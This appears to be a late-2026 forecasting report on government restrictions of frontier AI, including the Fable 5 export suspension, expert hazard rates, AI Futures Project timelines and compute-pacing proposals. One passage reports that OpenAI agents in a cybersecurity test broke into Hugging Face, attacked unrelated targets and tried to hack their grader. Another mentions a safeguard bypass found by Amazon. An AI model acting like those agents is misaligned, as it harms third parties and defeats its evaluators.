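On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The order stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing of new models.

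Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the government knew about the planned release and did not object. On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

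Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or providing it to any "foreign person". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Switching the models off for everyone was the only sure way to comply. With a few months' notice, Anthropic might have built an identity check and kept serving Americans. Forecasters therefore need to consider both whom a rule covers and how a company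 could comply by the deadline.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and let their foreign employees and Anthropic's use it too. Fable remained unavailable, and he reserved the right to change the requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

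The outcome was hard to predict even days before the suspension ended. In late June, Mowshowitz, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, discussed a 50 percent chance that Fable would return in July. He thought that if it did, the most likely reason would be that the government had let Anthropic check customers' identities rather than lifted the restriction.

### Whether using a model is an export

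Most export controls are public rules about categories of goods. The Commerce Department can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, but never on this scale.

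Lutnick relied on two powers. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Yet the order applied to foreigners from every country. The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

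The order could reach foreigners in the United States because export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt counts as such a release, because the user never sees the model's weights. The department could argue that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers, but that is a weak reason to treat the answers as a controlled release. The department's rules on these domestic releases exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

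Legion, a legal-technology company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later. Weak legal authority may shorten a restriction, but it doesn't prevent an official from imposing one, so someone who correctly judged the order's legal basis to be weak could still have been surprised by it. Court challenges can also be slow, and the courts took much longer than 18 days to end the tariffs of 2025.

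### What remained disputed

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June 2026, said the demonstration the company had reviewed found only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In a later account, Anthropic added that Fable had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company said every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

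Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a stake in the result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the findings. Anthropic said that government researchers who tested its safeguards agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. An official said other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they were no more capable than Mythos. When the controls ended, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reports.

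These accounts imply different standards. Anthropic asked whether the bypass gave attackers anything they could not get from other models. The government seems to have asked whether anyone could get around the safeguards of a model this capable, and how the company responded. Anthropic warned that applying such a standard to every company would essentially stop new releases, because no developer can make perfect safeguards.

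Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks suspicious requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models and computing power for testing them. It is unclear whether the filter or these promises mattered more to Lutnick.

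Four members of the House, two from each party, had asked him in a letter on 18 June what criteria he would use to lift the order (US House of Representatives, 2026). On 3 August, five Democratic senators were still asking by letter for the criteria for imposing and lifting such restrictions (US Senate, 2026). Without published criteria, forecasters have little basis for judging which model might be restricted next.

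### The expert forecast as hazard rates

From 19 May to 10 June, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for the ninth time. In one question, it asked the experts when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034.

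To convert these into hazard rates, start with the chance that no restriction has happened yet, which is 75 percent in 2028, 50 percent in 2030 and 25 percent in 2034. If the hazard rate is constant between two dates, it equals:

ln(chance of no restriction by the first date / chance of none by the second) / years between them

This gives a rate of ln(0.75 / 0.50) / 2, or 0.20 a year, from 2028 to 2030, and ln(0.50 / 0.25) / 4, or 0.17 a year, from 2030 to 2034. A rate of 0.20 means an 18 percent chance of a restriction within a year, because 1 − e^(−0.20) is 0.18. The rate and the probability are close only when the rate is small.

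The institute's summary gives years without exact dates. This matters only for the first period, since the later ones last two and four years either way.

| Period | Hazard rate if "by 2028" means 1 January | Hazard rate if it means 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 to 2028 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 2028 to 2030 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2030 to 2034 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

On the first reading, the experts expected the risk to stay roughly level. On the second, they expected it to nearly double after 2028.

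The experts could have given a lower rate after 2030 without expecting governments to become more relaxed, because several years without a restriction would be a reason to lower the estimate. The medians for the three dates may also come from different experts, in which case the rates describe the panel and not any one person's view.

### Why the order did not count

The LEAP question was about initial public releases, and the institute did not count the June order because it came after both models were out. That reason clearly applies to Fable, which had been public for three days. Mythos 5 had gone only to selected partners, so the reason applies less clearly to it, although there was no public release for the order to stop.

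Some experts had predicted a late date partly because governments usually regulate the use of a technology rather than its publication. The order fits that pattern because it restricted the use of a released model. Those experts could be right about the form of intervention and still be surprised by how soon it came.

A thinly traded question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*, used a different definition. It covered both released and unreleased models, but only if a government legally required OpenAI or xAI to restrict access before 2027. Traders put the chance at 40 percent. The table compares both definitions with a broader one that might suit a business customer.

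| Event | LEAP question | Manifold question | Government action reduces or delays public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order on Fable 5 | No, already released | No, different company | Yes |
| Limited first release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Unclear, since it followed a request | Probably not, for the same reason | Yes |
| Google's decision to withhold Gemini 4 Argon | No, the company's choice | No | No |

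These definitions are all valid, but a forecaster cannot use a probability estimated under one definition for another. A company that depends on Fable needs the broad definition and a forecast of how long it would lose access. A lawyer studying compulsory licensing would care more about the difference between an order and a request.

Forecasting both a broad and a narrow version of an event also helps catch inconsistent estimates, because the narrow version cannot be more likely than the broad one. If a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that a government will reduce access by order or request, and thinks half of such cases would involve an order, the chance of an order is at most about 15 percent.

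### Whether the question has now been answered

In late June the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026). OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners on 26 June. The administration cleared it for wide release on 7 July, and OpenAI planned to launch it publicly on 9 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

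This was a restriction before public release, on security grounds. It meets the LEAP definition if a government's request for a delay counts as restricting a release. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused, so it was not entirely free to refuse. The institute said it would monitor GPT-5.6 and related models for this reason.

A more recent report gives stronger evidence for answering yes to the LEAP question. On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency was examining unreleased models more closely than the public knew and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". If so, a major government has probably already done what the question describes. But VandeHei does not name the models or say whether the companies received binding orders, so the report alone cannot settle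 the question.

The experts' rates in the first row of the table imply a 5 to 9 percent chance of a restriction by that date. Someone who expected one restriction a year on average would have given 39 percent. A restriction by then would therefore be roughly four to seven times as likely at the faster rate. That ratio is substantial evidence that the panel's near-term rate was too low, though it comes from only one event.

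Secret reviews also make future questions harder to resolve. Google cited safety concerns when it withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public in September, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Outsiders can more easily believe such an explanation when government requests are public. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance that a restriction happens separately from the chance that it becomes known.

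### What the suspension changed

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Fable completed 16.1 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance work, about twice as many as the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8. By that measure, the suspension cut the ability of the best publicly available model by about half overnight, until 1 July. Most customers had used Fable for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it. An order against a year-old model would have disrupted far more work.

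There is little evidence of lasting changes in customers' plans. The senators warned that businesses and allied governments might avoid American models if they could lose access without notice. They pointed out that the share price of a Chinese AI developer on a US trade blacklist had roughly doubled after the order. Investors may have expected customers to switch, but the rise doesn't show whether customers did, and other news could have caused it.

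The theory of tariff threats suggests that the risk of a suspension would mainly change the plans of customers who can't easily switch models. A firm that can replace one model with another in an afternoon has little reason to wait, just as a manufacturer that can resell a production line can safely invest in it. A hospital that must retest its whole system after changing models would lose more from a suspension, so it has more reason to wait.

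There is no sign that the order slowed capability progress. It did not ban training, but it stopped Anthropic's foreign employees from using the newest models for two weeks. Even if losing the two models had cancelled all of the roughly twofold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic, two weeks at half speed would have set progress back by only one week. The actual delay was probably much shorter, because staff still had older models. At METR's current growth rate, even an 18-day delay across the entire frontier would have shortened time horizons by only 11 percent, too little to detect with existing measurements.

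The episode probably had a more lasting effect on how companies release models. In June an official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and GPT-5.6 did so within two weeks. A 30-day wait for approval of every new frontier model would shorten the longest time horizon available to the public by about 17 percent, without changing its growth rate. Rejecting a model outright could cause a longer delay, because the public would have to wait for a revised version or a successor.

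## AI timelines that assume no deliberate slowdown

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, estimates when AI will take over the work of programmers and AI researchers. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates AI research during 2027. The group's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

### From computing power to a date

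The group's model centers on effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI with the efficiency of the software. A developer that learns to reach the same ability with half the computing power has doubled its effective compute. Software improves through experiments, which need chips, code and research taste (skill at choosing which experiments to run). In the model, AI does a growing share of the coding and later supplies some of the taste, so better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The need for chips limits this effect, because faster coding does not create more of them.

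The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody can directly measure how much effective compute that would take, so the group first estimated it from METR's time horizons, which meant choosing how long a horizon to require. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one, at 80 percent reliability. At his estimate of four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the same update, so perhaps a third of the shift came from the lower requirement and the rest from new data and a faster estimated trend.

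In August 2026 the group added two more ways to set the requirement. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on Epoch AI's capability index. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

### Working the uplift extrapolation

An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the simple version of the method extrapolates uplift minus 1. It needs the uplift today, the time that uplift minus 1 takes to double, and the uplift at which AI counts as an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2, five months and 20:

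log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 = 4.25 × 5 = 21 months

Counted from mid-August, this gives May 2028, the date that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

| Estimates | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32 needed instead of 20 | 25 | September 2028 |
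| Uplift today of 1.2 instead of 2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today of 4 instead of 2 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months instead of five | 15 | November 2027 |

The forecast depends least on the choice of finishing line, which is the method's main advantage over time horizons. It depends more on the present uplift, and estimates of that vary widely. A METR experiment found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thinks this is too low because many developers who rely on AI refused to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4.

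The doubling time also comes partly from Anthropic surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this estimate to 3.5 months because the newer model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of the long-run trend. The surveys are not strictly comparable because the first figure is a median among heavy users and the second is a geometric mean.

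The full model also lets the growth rate change as AI takes over more of the work. After adjusting its output by judgement, the three forecasters gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

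The methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods share a model of how research speeds up, and each forecaster chose the estimates for all three. The forecasters admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

### As fast as is technically feasible

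Until August it was unclear whether the group's dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but the forecasters had not thought much about such slowdowns, and some had assumed there would be none. They decided that from then on all their forecasts would describe what happens if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, because they considered this more informative than trying to weigh the chances of various slowdowns. Changes between their earlier and later dates may therefore partly reflect a change in what they were forecasting.

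AI timelines that assume no deliberate slowdown leave out policy changes that could matter more than any of their technical estimates. A company planning its hiring, or a student choosing a career, wants to know when these systems will exist. If governments halt training for three years, a perfect forecast of the technically feasible date will be three years too early for their purposes.

A government deciding whether to halt training, however, needs the date without a halt. A forecast that already included the government's likely decision would be hard to use, and publishing it might change the decision. The technical and political questions also need different evidence. These are good reasons to forecast technical progress and policy separately, but readers who need an unconditional date still have to estimate the chance of a slowdown themselves.

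Assuming no deliberate slowdown can mean considering only the futures in which none happens, or imagining that all restrictions are removed. In the invented example at the beginning of this report, governments restrict AI mostly when it is advancing fast. Progress is fast in only 31 percent of the futures without a restriction, but someone who imagines removing all restrictions should still give fast progress the 50 percent probability it has across all futures. The AI Futures model contains no slowdowns, so its dates apply to the second case. They would be too early as a forecast of what we will see if no slowdown happens.

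The condition is also hard to check afterwards. On a strict reading, it was already false when the group adopted it, because Anthropic's foreign staff had lost access to the company's newest models for two weeks in June. By November the group was assuming only "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is easier to satisfy but leaves open whether a three-month pause would count. If a substantial slowdown occurs, nobody will be able to score the forecast dates.

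### The November 2026 update

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, based on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

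METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. That is 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues derive the same figure from METR's report and note that it was far above what their model had predicted. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of an AI speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4 percent.

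A surprise of this size should reduce confidence in the model. Suppose a forecaster had been 80 percent sure that the model was sound, and had given such a speed-up a 30 percent chance if it was not. By Bayes's rule, the forecaster's confidence in the model should fall to about 35 percent. Doubts about METR's estimate would make the drop smaller. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

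The group now forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone than the Automated Coder. A company would rather rely on this AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The November update estimates its arrival in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
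| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The earliest date comes from the model that had just failed. Discarding the simulations that don't match METR's estimate is the right correction if only the model's parameters were off, but if its structure is wrong, the few surviving simulations may match by accident. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no strong conclusion. Also requiring the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026 made the dates later.

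All the forecasters concluded that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. In the same post, they called for an industry-wide pause, so they hope the forecast's assumption of no deliberate slowdown proves false.

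Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 percent. This lower estimate seems reasonable because most of the methods in the table depend on data from one company, and several depend on its employees' reports of their own productivity.

### Changes of pace without a change of policy

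No new rule caused the acceleration at Anthropic. An earlier acceleration, which Epoch AI found in three capability measures, also seems to have had a technical cause. Epoch AI attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A forecaster who sees the trend change soon after a new policy should therefore not assume that the policy caused it.

The cause matters because some accelerations cannot last. Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that the jump in ability with Mythos might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat. In that case, capabilities would have jumped once and then grown at the old rate. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese account of METR's report, notes that METR ruled out changes in training compute as the explanation, but that the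 public version of the report omits the evidence.

Mowshowitz explains that data from public models fit a single jump at Mythos about as well as they fit faster growth, and that the case for faster growth depends on Anthropic's unreleased models. A graph published by OpenAI offers some further support. It shows how well the company's models predict text during their first stage of training, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, see a remarkable acceleration in it over the past year or so.

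Uncertainty about the pace of AI progress can outweigh the effect of a policy. If a time horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, after two years it will be about nine times as long as if it had doubled every seven months. A complete six-month halt during those two years would reduce the faster-growing horizon to about a third of what it would otherwise be.

### The forecast of a plateau

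The trend could also slow without any policy. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fits METR's data on 15 leading models with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that grows exponentially at first and then levels off. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth in hours per month is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025, before the paper was published.

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the fitted curve's inflection point, had a time horizon of about three hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The curve therefore implies a ceiling of less than six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared, and METR reported up to 27 hours in November. The November figure comes from a different set of tasks, but the gap is too large for the change in tasks to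 explain.

The paper's second model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies two sigmoids, one for an AI system's basic abilities and one for its reasoning. The inflection point is November 2024 for basic abilities and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November is evidence against that flattening, though a few months is a short test of a forecast that runs to 2029.

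Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last inflection point. The percentage growth rate falls as each component matures. With three equal components, it drops to two thirds of its original value, then to one third, and then towards zero. So an acceleration like that of 2026 would require a new component, and AI's own contribution to research is an obvious candidate.

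The failure of the first curve doesn't refute their broader argument that steady exponential growth may be a series of breakthroughs, each of which fades, with no guarantee of another. They said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast. Their fit also shows how much the result depends on the error measure. The sigmoid fitted far better than METR's exponential when error was measured in squared hours, which gives the last few models most of the weight. But METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, where a doubling counts equally at any length.

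### Why other experts give dates decades later

In the eighth wave of the LEAP survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

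The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 0.8, the probability that it does, gives an unconditional chance of about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The chance passes 50 percent only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

Differing definitions explain little of the gap between LEAP's forecast and the AI Futures Project's. LEAP's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk occupation. The AI Futures Project sets a higher bar for an AI that can automate all white-collar work, which must beat top experts at virtually everything. LEAP also requires that the AI be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and that most panellists recognise it. These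 extra requirements could add some years to LEAP's forecast, but hardly two decades.

The surveys also took place at different times. LEAP's experts answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, the biggest reason for the project's new dates. Kokotajlo moved his estimate for the Superhuman AI Researcher by a year or two in response. A similar shift would leave the LEAP median in the late 2040s.

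LEAP did not ask its experts to assume there would be no regulation, war or voluntary pause, so their dates should be later than the AI Futures Project's even if the two groups agreed about the technology. But slowdowns would have to be both likely and very long to explain a gap of more than 20 years. In the project's *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends but does not predict, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

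Most of the gap therefore seems to be a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Another question in the same survey supports this. It asked when a model would succeed on 80 percent of software tasks that take a person eight hours. The experts' median was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Mythos at three hours and six minutes. Reaching eight hours would take another 1.4 doublings, which would happen by early 2027 even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. The question is precisely defined and the date is near, so a median of 2030 implies that many experts expected growth to slow sharply.

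The experts have already been too cautious once. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and Mythos had almost reached that by May. This is evidence against their near-term forecasts, but weaker evidence against their forecasts about 2050, because an expert can underestimate progress on software tasks and still be right that automating every desk job takes much longer.

### What less computing power would do

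Limits on computing power are the easiest kind of slowdown to model. In August, the AI Futures Project began explicitly simulating the training of the leading company's newest AI model. A software improvement now raises capabilities only after the company has trained a model with it, so a company with less computing power takes longer to benefit from its own discoveries. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely in the simulation and lets the group estimate the effect of policies that take computing power away from AI development.

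*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies publish audited accounts of their chip use and move most of their chips from capability research to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the share used for capabilities at 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay the start of self-accelerating AI research by a year. In their example, a company begins with 64 percent of its chips in capability research, so the cap divides that computing power by 4.3. If the company's total computing power triples every year, capability research would take 16 months to regain its earlier computing power. The estimate of a year is therefore plausible, although Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

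*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) considers slower growth in computing power instead of a single cut. In its model, time horizons depend on training compute and on algorithms, and algorithms improve as companies spend more computing power on research. Because both computing power and time horizons grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of computing power. Using OpenAI's own projections, in which growth in computing power slows, the paper estimates that AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at 80 percent reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

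A single cut delays all later milestones by the same amount, while a lasting fall in growth delays distant milestones more than near ones. The next table compares a cut that delays progress by one year with a rule that halves the growth rate of computing power. It starts from a time horizon of 27 hours that would otherwise double every 3.6 months, and assumes that the rule also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

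| Milestone | No limit | Single cut | Growth rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 9 months | 21 months | 19 months |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 34 months | 45 months |

The single cut delays every milestone by the same amount, while slower growth delays later milestones more. Anyone forecasting a policy's effect therefore has to specify whether the policy lowers the level of computing power or its growth rate.

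The proportional rule is a doubtful guide to 2027. The world's AI hardware grew more slowly after 2023 while time horizons grew faster, and METR did not think training compute explained the acceleration at Anthropic. Whitfill and colleagues' assumptions also rule out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms fast enough to keep accelerating without more chips. The AI Futures Project considers such a loop possible. If one occurs, slowing the growth of computing power would delay milestones by less than the table shows once AI does most of the research. A large, immediate cut in computing power might still slow progress, because AI systems doing research need chips to run on and to test their ideas.

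## Forecasting whether governments or companies will slow AI

In spring 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, about 20 people took part in a two-day workshop on which AI policies governments would adopt and how much those policies would help. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran it with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause in AI development. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the median forecasts. Many are conditional, giving the chance of a restriction with and without an AI incident, or the chance of a dangerous outcome with and without a restriction. AI timelines that assume no deliberate slowdown omit these probabilities.

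### The workshop's scenarios and probabilities

The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030. In "The Pause Perdures", society stops AI development at roughly the level of GPT-5 and enforces the limit. In "Gatekeeper", an international body controls the only superintelligent system and prevents rivals. In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", people hand more and more decisions to competing companies' AI systems, until the human population is falling and few people know it. In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly uses AI to build a self-improving successor, and humanity is extinct by 2030. The organisers asked experts what would push the world towards each scenario and turned the most important answers into forecasting questions. On average, only five or six people forecast each question.

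| Event | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on computing capacity by 2027 | 15% |
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% |
| US limits on training compute by 2025, if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happens first | 30% |
| The same limits, without such a catastrophe | 10% |
| Rules by 2027 to stop language models from calling themselves through an API | 7% |
| US–China treaty on transparency about large training runs by 2030 | 16% |
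| Three of the largest AI companies jointly commit to restraint before 2027 | 50% |

Participants gave a 90 percent chance that language models would improve the software that lets them act as agents. The chance fell to 67 percent under the rules on APIs, the interfaces through which programs use a model, and to 60 percent if the US also banned the open release of powerful models. Participants gave the API rules only a 7 percent chance, so including them lowers the overall forecast only slightly, from 90 to 88 percent (0.07 × 67 + 0.93 × 90).

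Some of the answers are inconsistent. The workshop gave a moderate catastrophe an 80 percent chance by 2030. Assuming a constant hazard rate, that implies a 33 to 43 percent chance by 2025, depending on whether the dates mean the start or the end of the year. Weighting the 30 and 10 percent estimates by those odds gives a 17 to 19 percent chance of compute limits by 2025, which is more than the 15 percent for 2027. Different people probably answered these questions, and the exact wording may have differed, but a quick calculation like this would have exposed the inconsistency during the workshop.

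### How the forecasts turned out

In October 2023, five months after the workshop's report, President Joe Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government. The 15 percent forecast therefore has a very poor Brier score of 0.72. Participants had repeatedly argued that policy would follow a warning shot, but no AI disaster preceded the order. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

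The question about companies was whether they would issue "a joint statement committing to constrain capabilities development or deployment". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. This promise arguably satisfies the wording, but there is no sign that it slowed anyone down.

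The forecasters were right to doubt that the US would limit training compute. With a few weeks of 2026 left, no federal rule limits it.

### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was a catastrophe

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them.

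The workshop defined a moderate catastrophe as a disaster, or several within 30 days, that leads a senior official to publicly express concern. The official must be a head of state, cabinet member or similar figure from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The concern requirement is easy to meet, since a single statement from a British cabinet minister would be enough. But there must also be a disaster, and Amodei, who takes the break-in very seriously, concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. On an ordinary reading, the incident doesn't meet the definition.

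The incident was still the kind of warning that participants expected to push governments to act. Their 30 percent forecast covered only limits adopted by 2025, so the incident cannot count for or against it, but it does test the reasoning behind it.

### What followed by December 2026

Most of what followed was a signal, meaning evidence about future policy that changes no rule. Some companies did change their own rules.

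| 2026 | Event | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| July | Employees' letter | Signal |
| August to October | OpenAI's two pauses | Temporary, but followed by lasting company rules |
| September | Amodei's first essay | Signal, plus one lasting commitment by Anthropic |
| September | White House accord | Signal |
| September to November | Lawsuits | Signals, unless a court orders a change |
| November | Midterm elections | Changes the chance of a law from January 2027 |
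| November | Anthropic's waiting period and training delay | Company rules, one of them an experiment |
| By December | Three federal proposals | Signals |

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes "Pacing the Frontier", a July letter signed by employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked the US government to help develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

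OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning in August, according to Axios. It paused work again from 20 September to 1 October, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Both pauses were temporary, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes new standing rules within the company. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and models need one review before staff can use them and another before release.

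In his September essay, Amodei argued that companies must slow the growth of capabilities. He promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and he called for limits agreed first among companies in democracies and then with authoritarian governments. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed with him. The workshop had estimated about a 25 percent chance that Altman would publicly oppose an AI race by 2025.

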